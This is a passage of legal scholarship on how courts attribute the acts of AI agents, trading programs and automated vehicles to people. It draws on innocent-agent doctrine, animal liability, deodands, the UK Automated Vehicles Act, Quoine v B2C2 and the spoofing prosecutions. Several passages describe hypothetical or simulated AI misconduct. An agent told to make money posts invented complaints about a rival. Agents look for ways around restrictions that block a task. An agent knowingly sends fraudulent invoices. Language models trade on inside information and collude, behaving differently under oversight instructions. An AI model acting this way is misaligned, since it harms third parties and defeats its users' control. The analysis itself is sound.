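In *Michael*, the poison reached the baby through the nurse's son, a child whom the mother had never asked to do anything. In an older case, *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), a man tried to kill his wife with a poisoned apple, but she innocently passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. He was guilty of murdering the daughter, though he had not meant her to eat it. In both cases the poison killed someone, as the defendant had planned, and only the route or the victim differed from the plan. If the nurse's son had instead thrown the vial at another child and injured her eye, the mother's plan to kill the baby would hardly make her guilty of intentionally wounding that child.

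Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342* summarises a case in which a man arranged for an airline to carry drugs into Australia, then changed his mind and tried unsuccessfully to stop the shipment. The High Court upheld his conviction. The report of *Saunders* contains a more generous rule, under which someone who orders a killing and then expressly withdraws the order is not an accessory if the killer goes ahead. The difference makes sense because a killer who ignores the withdrawal makes his own decision to kill, whereas an airline that does not know what is in the box has not decided to carry drugs.

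In *Pinkstone*, the intermediary knew the truth. In October 1999, Anthony Pinkstone left a box containing 725 grams of methylamphetamine at the Sydney cargo counter of the airline Ansett, which flew it to Perth. Police officers in Ansett uniforms were waiting there, and one handed the box to the man who came to collect it. Pinkstone argued that the police had supplied the drug and that he had only attempted to supply it.

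Everyone accepted that the airline's carriage of the box counted as Pinkstone's own act. The Western Australian appeal court had held that the police officer's handover of the box did too, because Pinkstone intended exactly that. In the High Court, Justices McHugh and Gummow disagreed, since the officer knew what was happening and was not Pinkstone's innocent instrument. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Heydon would have reached the same result if the police had really taken the cargo over from Ansett, because the police would then have been acting independently of Pinkstone. He still lost his appeal, because "supply" in the drugs statute included sending, and Ansett had already carried the box to Perth and unloaded it.

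The law does not treat another person's act as the defendant's merely because the defendant wanted it to happen. If the intermediary knows the truth and shares the guilty purpose, he may be the perpetrator and the person who enlisted him only an accessory. In an 1845 case quoted by the High Court of Australia, an English judge said that a person who acts with guilty intent "is not the agent of any one". An informed adult's free choice can also affect causation by counting as an intervening act.

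### Is an AI agent more like a dog or a child?

Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu argued in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that rules about domesticated animals could help decide who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Kate Darling argues more broadly in *The New Breed* (2021) that robots are better compared to animals than to humans, because people have long worked with animals for abilities unlike human ones and have long had to decide who pays when an animal does damage.

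Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the analogy. She would make the human behind an AI system strictly liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. In her view, comparisons with animals, products or slaves all lead to the same result, because whoever or whatever did the harm cannot pay, so a keeper or owner must. That human is in effect a principal, and is also the only party regulators can give an incentive to prevent the harm.

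Lior is right that the employer and animal-keeper analogies both make a human pay, but the conditions differ. An employer's liability depends on whether the employee committed a wrong in the course of the job, while a keeper's may depend on what the keeper knew about the animal. The animal rules therefore avoid the question of whether software can commit a wrong. Neither analogy establishes the intent that some offences require.

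The court in *Fettes* considered what the handler had done and what he had risked. It did not need to find out whether the dog wanted to bite, and a court could take the same approach to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent has desires. Seng and Tan argue that machines, unlike humans, have no desires or preferences of their own. If they are right, an AI agent should be a simpler instrument than a dog.

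The distinction between directed and undirected conduct does apply to AI agents. In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to make $1 million, and it posted invented complaints about a rival's product. If she had told it to invent complaints, she would be like someone who sets a dog on a victim. If she had seen the drafts, suspected they were false and let the agent continue, she would be closer to the man who loosened the leash. In fact she asked only for profit, so the dog that knocks over a cyclist while fetching beer is a closer comparison.

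The rules on undirected animals could then determine who compensates the rival, but they depend on what is known about an animal's kind. In *Tarrant*, the jury could rely on common knowledge about German shepherds. It is much less clear what kind an AI agent belongs to. The same model may do little harm when it drafts emails and a great deal when it can make payments, and the developer may replace it within months.

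The English and American rules would also treat a widespread fault differently. Suppose that most AI agents respect restrictions in ordinary use but look for a way around them when a restriction blocks the task. Under the majority's reading in *Mirvahedy*, a keeper who knew about this could be liable, because the behaviour appears only in particular circumstances. Under the American rule for domestic animals, she could reply that her agent was no worse than others of its kind, and this defence would grow stronger as the fault became more common. A court could avoid this by classing AI agents with wild animals, but it would then impose strict liability on the keeper of a harmless calendar assistant too, unless it found a way to distinguish such assistants from more dangerous agents.

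The keeper of an AI agent is also harder to identify. The Henleys owned the horse and controlled the field. In the towel example, the developer, the buying service and the hotel manager share control. If strict liability should fall on whoever can best control the risk, the manager is usually the weakest candidate.

The innocent-agent cases fit well when a user has a crime in mind. The mother in *Michael* had planned the killing before anyone else touched the vial, so the court only had to connect the boy's act to her existing intent. A user who tells an agent to send fraudulent invoices is in the same position. When the user has no criminal plan and the agent devises the fraud, this reasoning fails because there is no guilty person a court could attribute the agent's act to.

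An AI agent might also identify the invoices as fraudulent and send them anyway. A human clerk who did this would no longer be an innocent instrument. If the same reasoning applied to software, the user could claim to be only an accessory to a crime with no perpetrator, which is the result the doctrine exists to prevent. The Law Commission's definition offers a better answer because a person can be innocent through lack of capacity as well as through ignorance. A five-year-old who knows that poison kills still cannot commit murder, and an adult who sends him to poison someone is still guilty. By analogy, the agent's ability to recognise a fraud should not help the user who ordered it.

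Because an agent can interpret instructions and devise plans, it is harder to infer that a user intended its methods, but she also has a means of control that an animal's keeper lacks. The Henleys had to rely on fences to keep their horses off the road, whereas a user can tell an agent not to deceive anyone. If she does and the agent posts false complaints anyway, the instruction is good evidence that she did not intend them. Leaving it out might be careless, but it would not show that she wanted anyone deceived.

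The instruction to an AI agent may also survive in writing. The jury in *Fettes* never learned what the man had said to his dog, but a court could read the user's exact words to her agent. In the case of the invented complaints, it would find that she had asked only for money.

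## Vehicles, their owners and the shift to automated driving

The Henleys had to compensate Mirvahedy, but no court held the horse responsible. If Mirvahedy had died in a similar collision in medieval England, an inquest jury could have declared the horse a deodand, and the Crown could have taken it.

A deodand (from the Latin for "to be given to God") was an animal or object that had caused someone's death. The owner lost it or paid the value the jury set, and the money was supposed to go to charity. In *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, Butler (2020) finds that both the legal treatises and the court records required the thing to have been moving when it caused the death. After a fulling mill killed a man in 1377, the jury named only the part that had moved and valued it at three shillings, and the miller kept the rest.

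The owner's conduct was formally irrelevant to a deodand. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* shows, however, that jurors seem to have had negligence in mind when they chose an object and set its price. Nine people died in a railway crash at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, and the jury set a deodand of £1,000 because the company had put third-class passengers between the engine and the heavy goods. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, largely under pressure from railway interests, and in the same year gave the families of people killed through someone's fault a right to sue for damages.

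American courts confiscated ships on similar reasoning. In June 1840 the brig Malek Adhel left New York on an ordinary trading voyage, carrying a cannon. Her captain, Joseph Nunez, began chasing other ships and firing at them, for reasons his crew never understood. He made one Portuguese captain pay $20 for a shot Nunez had just fired at him. The government admitted that the brig's owners had neither planned nor authorised any of this.

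In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also known as *Harmony v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship under an 1819 piracy statute, even though its owners were innocent. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the statute treated the ship as "the guilty instrument", whatever its owners had done. He reasoned that seizing the ship was "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", or of ensuring compensation for the victims. He also quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but noted that the crew sets a ship in motion and the master guides the crew. The owners got their cargo back because the statute mentioned only the vessel and they were innocent.

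In *The Palmyra* (1827), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Story had already separated a ship's liability from any person's guilt. The ship was a privateer sailing under a Spanish commission, and her lawyers argued that a court could not condemn her until another court had convicted someone of the piracy. Story replied that the offence was "attached primarily to the thing", so no conviction was needed. However, the judges disagreed about the facts, and the lower court's decision to release the ship stood.

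This approach lets a court avoid asking what the owner intended, and it works because a ship is valuable and hard to replace. It suits AI agents poorly, because the user of a forfeited agent could install another copy within minutes and the victim could not sell the first one. Seizing the account from which the agent makes payments would work better, but the court would then be taking the user's money and would need a reason to hold her liable.

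### The owner and the driver

Florida's courts found such a reason for cars. A car belonging to the Southern Cotton Oil Company injured Louis Anderson. The company accepted that its driver had been negligent but denied that it had to pay. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court upheld a $7,500 verdict against the company. The court called a motor vehicle on a public road a "dangerous instrumentality" and held its owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with the owner's knowledge or consent.

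The judges agreed that a car in a garage was almost harmless, but they were concerned with cars in operation, and they relied on accident figures. A leading treatise had denied that cars were dangerous machines, citing the five deaths they caused in Chicago in 1905. By 1919 cars were killing 420 people a year in Cook County, which includes Chicago, about twice as many as the railroads. The legal category therefore depended on evidence about how a technology behaved in use, and it could change with that evidence.

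Florida's courts later extended the doctrine to golf carts, airplanes and, in the Florida Supreme Court's *Rippy v. Shepard* (2012), farm tractors. The dissent in that case objected that the doctrine was unique to Florida and had no precise test, so a decision could depend on whether a machine seemed more dangerous than a golf cart. The majority repeated the court's usual justification that whoever entrusts a car to someone else is best placed to ensure there is money to pay for the damage.

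An owner can be liable without having done anything wrong, and may have little practical control over the car. Stramski, on a blog about the Florida Supreme Court, describes a man who bought a car for his wife during their divorce and stayed on the title as co-owner. He had no keys and no access to the garage, yet the court held that he could be liable after she killed someone with the car. Owners also can't avoid liability by showing that the driver ignored their orders. Under a rule like Florida's, a user who had told her AI agent not to deceive anyone would still have to pay if it did.

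However, the claimant must prove that the driver was at fault before the law attributes that fault to the owner. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal's *Arthur Sager v. Madalina Blanco and Ricardo F. Blanco* (2022) sets out the other limits. An owner is not liable for the negligence of a repair shop's employee or a thief, and neither is someone who holds only bare title while another person has the real benefit of the car. State law caps the liability of individuals who lend their cars, and since 2005 a federal statute has barred states from holding rental companies vicariously liable.

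That case also shows how differently the law treats drivers and owners. Ricardo Blanco had just assaulted his girlfriend and was fleeing in his mother's car when he reversed into a neighbour, Arthur Sager, and dragged him under the car. A criminal court convicted Blanco of aggravated battery with a deadly weapon. The car was his instrument, as a hammer would have been, and the intent was his own. Sager also sued the mother. The appeal court held that an owner is not vicariously liable when a driver deliberately uses the car as a weapon, unless that use was reasonably foreseeable. It sent the case back because nobody had yet determined whether the attack was foreseeable or whether, for the civil claim, Blanco had meant to hurt Sager.

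The same limit would apply to owners of AI agents. An agent that invents complaints about a rival seems closer to Blanco's use of the car than to careless driving. Its owner would therefore argue that she had lent out a shopping tool and could not have expected fraud, though published incidents weaken that argument.

### Drivers who let the car drive

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber had put Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down in the seconds before the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation.

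In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez's guilt therefore depended on how she had done her job of watching the road, and did not require treating the software's failure to brake as her decision.

California prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter, a more traditional charge. In 2019 his Tesla left a freeway with Autopilot engaged, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest and also received probation. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, so Riad was still legally the driver.

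*Benavides v Tesla* concerns the manufacturer's share of the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

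On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by a corporate defense firm, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla's advertising was part of the background. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 film, later revealed to be staged, in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

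Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce each filed a brief supporting Tesla. The coalition objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending after those briefs. Florida legislators had considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

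The jury divided responsibility by percentage, so it could treat McGee as a driver who had stopped watching and still hold Tesla responsible for part of the harm. The instrument rule does not allow this, because under it the car's movements are either McGee's act or somebody else's. Dividing responsibility works for compensation, but a criminal court cannot assign guilt by percentage.

### Statutes that replace the driver

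In all of these cases a human was supposed to be watching. Once nobody is, a legislature has to decide who the driver is.

Section 316.85 of Florida's statutes, as it stood in Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), first treated whoever switched on a car's autonomous technology as its operator, even if that person was not in the car. The legislature later reversed this. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2025), makes the automated driving system the operator once it is engaged, whether or not anyone is inside. A fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed human operator.

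The new rule applies "for purposes of this chapter", which covers traffic law. It protects the passenger from being treated as the driver, but it does not by itself identify who is responsible in her place, since a driving system cannot pay a fine. The rule also fits badly with the dangerous instrumentality doctrine, which depends on a driver's negligence, because software has no duty of care to breach. A court could compare the system's driving with a careful human's and treat anything worse as negligence, or it could leave the victim to sue the manufacturer. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida decision on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles as of June 2026.

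The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is more thorough, though Parliament left its main provisions to take effect later. Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The government assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways and fail for city streets. The authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, and how the self-driving feature is switched on and off. Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person or company of good repute and financial standing with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

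Some authorised cars will still need a human on board. While the self-driving feature is engaged, a person who is seated where she could take control but isn't doing so is the "user-in-charge". Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car enters a bus lane and she then takes over, she is not guilty of an offence for being there unless her own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

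The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so she is still liable if she is drunk. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or a car she chooses to leave badly parked. She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the feature runs outside its authorised area.

The Act also regulates how control returns to her. The car may issue a "transition demand" for her to take over by the end of a set period. The demand must be perceptible to her and give her enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. Her immunity ends when the period does, but the car must still deal safely with the situation if she fails to respond. If it does not, and an offence results, she keeps her immunity for that offence. In a prosecution, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period had not run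 out.

Section 49 nearly repeals the instrument rule for these cars. It treats the user-in-charge as the driver for all other purposes, but adds that this does not make the vehicle's behaviour hers "when it is not in fact so brought about". Where a car has no user-in-charge, regulations may require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology, as the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Department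 of Motor Vehicles then investigates and, if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. The manufacturer answers for what the car did while the technology was driving, but mainly as a permit holder, and nobody has to prove what the manufacturer intended.

### What would count as a handover to an AI agent?

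Better software alone did not change who counted as the driver. The law still treated Riad and McGee as driving, although both had software that could steer. In the British scheme, a statute changes the user's legal position at a moment the car can record, normally within an area where a public authority has judged the car safe. A named company then takes over responsibility for the driving.

No clear point marks when a user has handed control to an AI agent and may stop paying attention. The obvious candidate is when she starts the task, but she can usually still read along, interrupt or add instructions. Many agents pause for approval before a purchase or a deletion, which is a little like a transition demand, a car's request that the user take back control. The car must give her time to take over and keep driving safely in the meantime. An agent's request for approval may show her only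 one step out of hundreds, with little of the context she needs to judge it. If she approves the step without understanding it, treating her as having taken back control would be harsh, though the record will make it look as if she did.

An agent's permissions are the closest equivalent to an automated vehicle's operating area. A user or deployer can restrict the agent to certain websites, folders or amounts of money. These limits determine where it can act, but they are not evidence that it acts safely and legally there. A car's controls also do only a few things, most of which are covered by a single body of traffic law, whereas an agent with a browser may need to comply with consumer law in one step and copyright or employment law in the next.

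The British immunity also depends on separating the choice of destination, which the user-in-charge makes, from the driving. The statute excuses her only for how the car drives there. If she goes to a bank to rob it, she has no immunity for the robbery. An AI agent told to "make $1 million" also chooses most of the intermediate goals, so a similar immunity would excuse the user for those choices as well as for how the agent carried them out.

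A legislature could still copy the scheme for narrow tasks. A regulator could test an agent that pays invoices from approved suppliers up to a fixed amount, and a statute could name the company responsible for the agent's mistakes once the user switches it on. In the towel example, that would at least settle which of the three parties should have prevented a bad payment. The two-year supply contract would fall outside the tested area, so the instrument rule would again apply to the hotel manager.

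## Trading programs and the knowledge of the people who wrote them

The British scheme for self-driving cars mostly avoids the question of what anyone knew or intended, but courts often have to answer it in contract and criminal cases. They faced it in cases about trading programs well before cases about AI agents. These programs make deals in fractions of a second, and people see the deals only afterwards. When a rule requires knowledge or intent, a court has to decide whose earlier knowledge or intent counts.

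### A fallback price of ten bitcoin

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can find someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades on its exchange.

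B2C2, an English firm, also traded on the exchange, using a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The program calculated prices in steps, starting with the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, the first step would fail and the program would stop, so Boonen added a fallback price. For sales of ether, he first set a very high figure, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

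On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days, the remaining orders dwindled. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually estimated the cost of closing their positions, and the shortage of orders distorted the estimate. The software classed both customers as at risk of not repaying and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price.

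On 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because a filled order was "irreversible" under the exchange's terms.

### Whose knowledge of the mistake?

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows this. If the other side did not know but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, a court may set the contract aside. In the laser printer case, *Chwee Kin Keong*, the buyers saw a $3,854 printer on sale for $66 and realised the price was wrong, whereas nobody at B2C2 saw the ether trades until the next morning.

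Quoine asked the trial judge to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor, where the error would have been obvious. In *2019 SGHCI 3* (2019), the judge rejected this comparison as artificial because everyone had chosen to trade without human involvement. Quoine also argued, relying partly on Chopra and White, that trading algorithms are the legal agents of their users. The judge declined to decide what the legal relationship was.

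The judge reasoned instead from how the programs worked. They had "no mind of their own" and did only what their programmers had written them to do, so he compared them to a robot assembling a car and to a kitchen blender. With a blender, what matters is what the cook who fills and starts it knows. But the person who switches on a trading program may have no idea why it sets a particular price, so the judge looked to what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

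The judge found that Boonen had added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He did not believe that only a mistaken buyer would pay it, so B2C2 did not know of the customers' mistake.

The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed about the contracts by four to one. It adopted the programmer-knowledge test but extended the relevant period beyond the time of programming, up to when the contract was made. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake after writing the program could leave it running to profit from the error. The court also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program during that period.

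The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that nobody can know of a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The court replied that the programmer only needs to have had a type of mistake in mind. A judge should ask whether the programmer wrote the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit this. Boonen met neither condition. The court said that to have known of this mistake, he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events.

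The court had another reason for rejecting the argument that the contracts were void. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, so the customers' only mistake was about whether the exchange would function properly, not about the price term. The court therefore did not strictly need the knowledge test for that part of its decision.

Under this test, a programmer who gives little thought to what could go wrong has less knowledge for a court to find. A court can reduce this problem by granting relief where he should have known, but only if he also behaved unconscionably.

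### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority had left out whether anything in the market that day could explain such a price, which would normally matter most. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had in effect answered this at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

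The majority thought the email came too late to show what B2C2 knew when the contracts were made and, if anything, suggested that Boonen had not planned to exploit such a breakdown. Lord Mance replied that people who trade by computer do not accept every result unconditionally, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have limited the remedy to protect innocent third parties, so a court could have let the trades stand if B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to someone else at a normal price.

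The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, and exchanges can write their own rules for absurd prices. Quoine added such a rule in September 2017. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply to AI agents, because a court could recognise an obvious error without reconstructing a programmer's plans. However, it only determines whether someone may keep a windfall. It could not support a charge of fraud, because showing that a reasonable trader would have spotted the error does not prove that anyone did.

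### What "deterministic" means

The Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. It then restated this as a program that does only what its programmer wrote and can't develop its own responses. Both descriptions were true of Boonen's program, but a trained AI model can always produce the same output from the same input without fitting the second description.

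A neural network with fixed settings and no random element will, in principle, always give the same answer to the same question, but no programmer chose that answer, and it may surprise its developers as much as anyone else. Conversely, a program that picks at random from three prices gives varying outputs, but its programmer chose all three prices and can explain why.

The court's reasoning depends on the second description. The court started with a price, identified the person who had chosen it, and asked why he had. A company could make an AI agent perfectly repeatable even though no person had chosen the agent's prices.

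The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He decided only what the case required and did not say whose knowledge would count for such a computer. But he quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who predicted in 2018 that judges would manage to identify the governing mind behind a factory staffed by robots, as they do for corporations.

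In the towel example, suppose the supplier misplaces a decimal point and the agent accepts the price at once. The developer's engineers did not choose any towel prices, and the hotel manager asked only for cheap towels. If she saw the quotation and let the agent continue, her knowledge would count under the Court of Appeal's extended period. If she did not see it, a court applying the test might find that no one knew of the mistake, even if the agent's output had described the price as an obvious error.

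### Michael Coscia's decoys

In 2010 the United States made spoofing a crime. The statute defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A spoofer places large orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, uses a smaller order to profit from the price movement, and cancels the large ones.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two trading programs. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper. Coscia's program placed a small order to sell slightly above the market price, then large orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand look strong. Once he had sold five contracts, it placed a small order to buy and offered 184 contracts for sale, which pushed the price down again. The program cancelled the large orders as soon as he had bought. The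 round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, his programs placed more than 450,000 large orders, and he made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so his cancellations didn't distinguish him from anyone else. The court replied that a lawful trader may cancel an order because of something that happens later, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to be filled.

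The program's design was important evidence of this. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when the small order had been filled, or when another trader began to fill a large order. The last condition is the most revealing, because a trader who really wants to sell 50 contracts has little reason to withdraw the order as soon as someone starts buying them. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these safeguards, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

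His trading record was consistent with the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The court said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but the evidence as a whole allowed a jury to find intent. It upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

Coscia could not have considered each large order individually, but his intention when he commissioned and used the programs covered them all, much as the dog's owner intended beer runs in general. This reasoning works because the programs carried out the plan he had described to Park.

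### The programmer who built a tool for someone else

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a trading program with a "back-of-book" function for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2018), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the function continually modified Sarao's orders so that they stayed last in the queue. This made other traders less likely to fill the orders before he could cancel them.

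Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. According to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019), the central issue in the second charge was whether he knew how Sarao would use the software. Perkins Coie reports that Thakkar had never met Sarao in person, and that Thakkar said Sarao had told him only that he planned to keep his orders at the back of the queue. Edge received about $24,000 for the work and no share of the profits.

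Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. He also refused to give the jury an instruction on wilful blindness that would have made it easier to find that Thakkar knew. According to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, the defence pointed to lawful uses of the program, such as cancelling orders that are not filled immediately. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case.

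In the civil case, the CFTC agreed to dismiss its claims against Thakkar. Rosen (2020) reports in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* that Edge agreed to pay $72,600 and accepted a finding that it had written the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof. The court entered the order in September 2020 (CFTC, *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement*, 2020). However, the finding came from a settlement, and under the order's terms it does not bind any other party (CFTC, 2020).

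Coscia's program was good evidence of his intent because he had ordered those features for his own trading. Sarao's program was weaker evidence against Thakkar because the prosecution also had to prove what Thakkar knew about Sarao's plans. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent is even further removed from a customer's plans, since the agent has many lawful uses and the developer may never learn that a particular customer exists.

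### Prices that nobody specified

In both spoofing cases, a person had written the rule for handling the orders. A program can also learn such rules by trial and error, and many experiments use a simple method called Q-learning.

The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

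new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The programmer chooses both numbers, the list of possible actions and the measure of profit. The estimates, which determine what the program does, come from its experience.

Suppose two petrol stations use such programs. Each earns $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $150. If the rival's program has come to respond to a cut with two days of low prices, undercutting brings in $150 + $60 + $60 = $270 over three days, while keeping the high price brings in $300. As long as later profits count nearly as much as immediate ones, the estimate for the high price will end up higher, although neither owner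 wrote a rule about punishing price cuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that this can happen in simulation. In their basic experiment, two programs each chose from 15 prices, could remember only the previous round, and could communicate only through prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

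*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) addresses the objection that such slow learning would hardly matter in a real market. It tested a newer method that can set any price rather than choosing from a list. The two programs received only market prices and their own profits, but could still reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That is about 137 years if prices change once a day, but only five weeks if they change every minute. In 36% of runs, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

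*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, had warned that some of the Q-learning results did not hold when random noise was added, and that better learning might sometimes make collusion harder. Frick's results weaken the second warning but do not address the one about noise, because demand in the simulated market had no random element.

High prices can arise without punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe "spontaneous coupling", in which the programs' estimates become statistically linked as they learn. The programs then periodically move together to actions that are more profitable than the competitive ones. An investigator looking for signs of retaliation would miss this coordination.

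### Learning to trade

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji extended this work to financial markets. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) outlines their model, in which market makers set prices by a fixed rule while better-informed traders use programs that learn how much to buy or sell. Suppose these traders discover that a share priced at $10 is worth $12. If they all buy heavily, the price rises towards $12 and their profit shrinks, but if they all buy less, the price might reach only $10.50, leaving $1.50 of profit on each share.

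*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the programs learned to trade less aggressively without agreement, communication or intent, and that this made prices less informative and trading harder for others. The review describes two ways this happened. In one, the threat of punishment deterred each program from trading aggressively, but only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. In the other, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity", the programs shared the same learning bias. After a few unlucky losses, for example, they might all stop trying aggressive trades before learning what such trades earn on average. This second kind persisted even in efficient markets.

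In simulations, language models have traded on inside information and colluded as sellers. The review covers 2025 experiments with simulated auctions in which letting the sellers' agents communicate made collusion more likely. Some models colluded more than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed how the models behaved.

The same learning process could produce something like spoofing. A program might be able to place and cancel orders of any size, with profit as its only reward. If placing large orders and soon cancelling them makes its small orders more profitable, its value estimates for that sequence will rise. The program might end up with fill rates like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify, as Park did, that someone had asked for a decoy.

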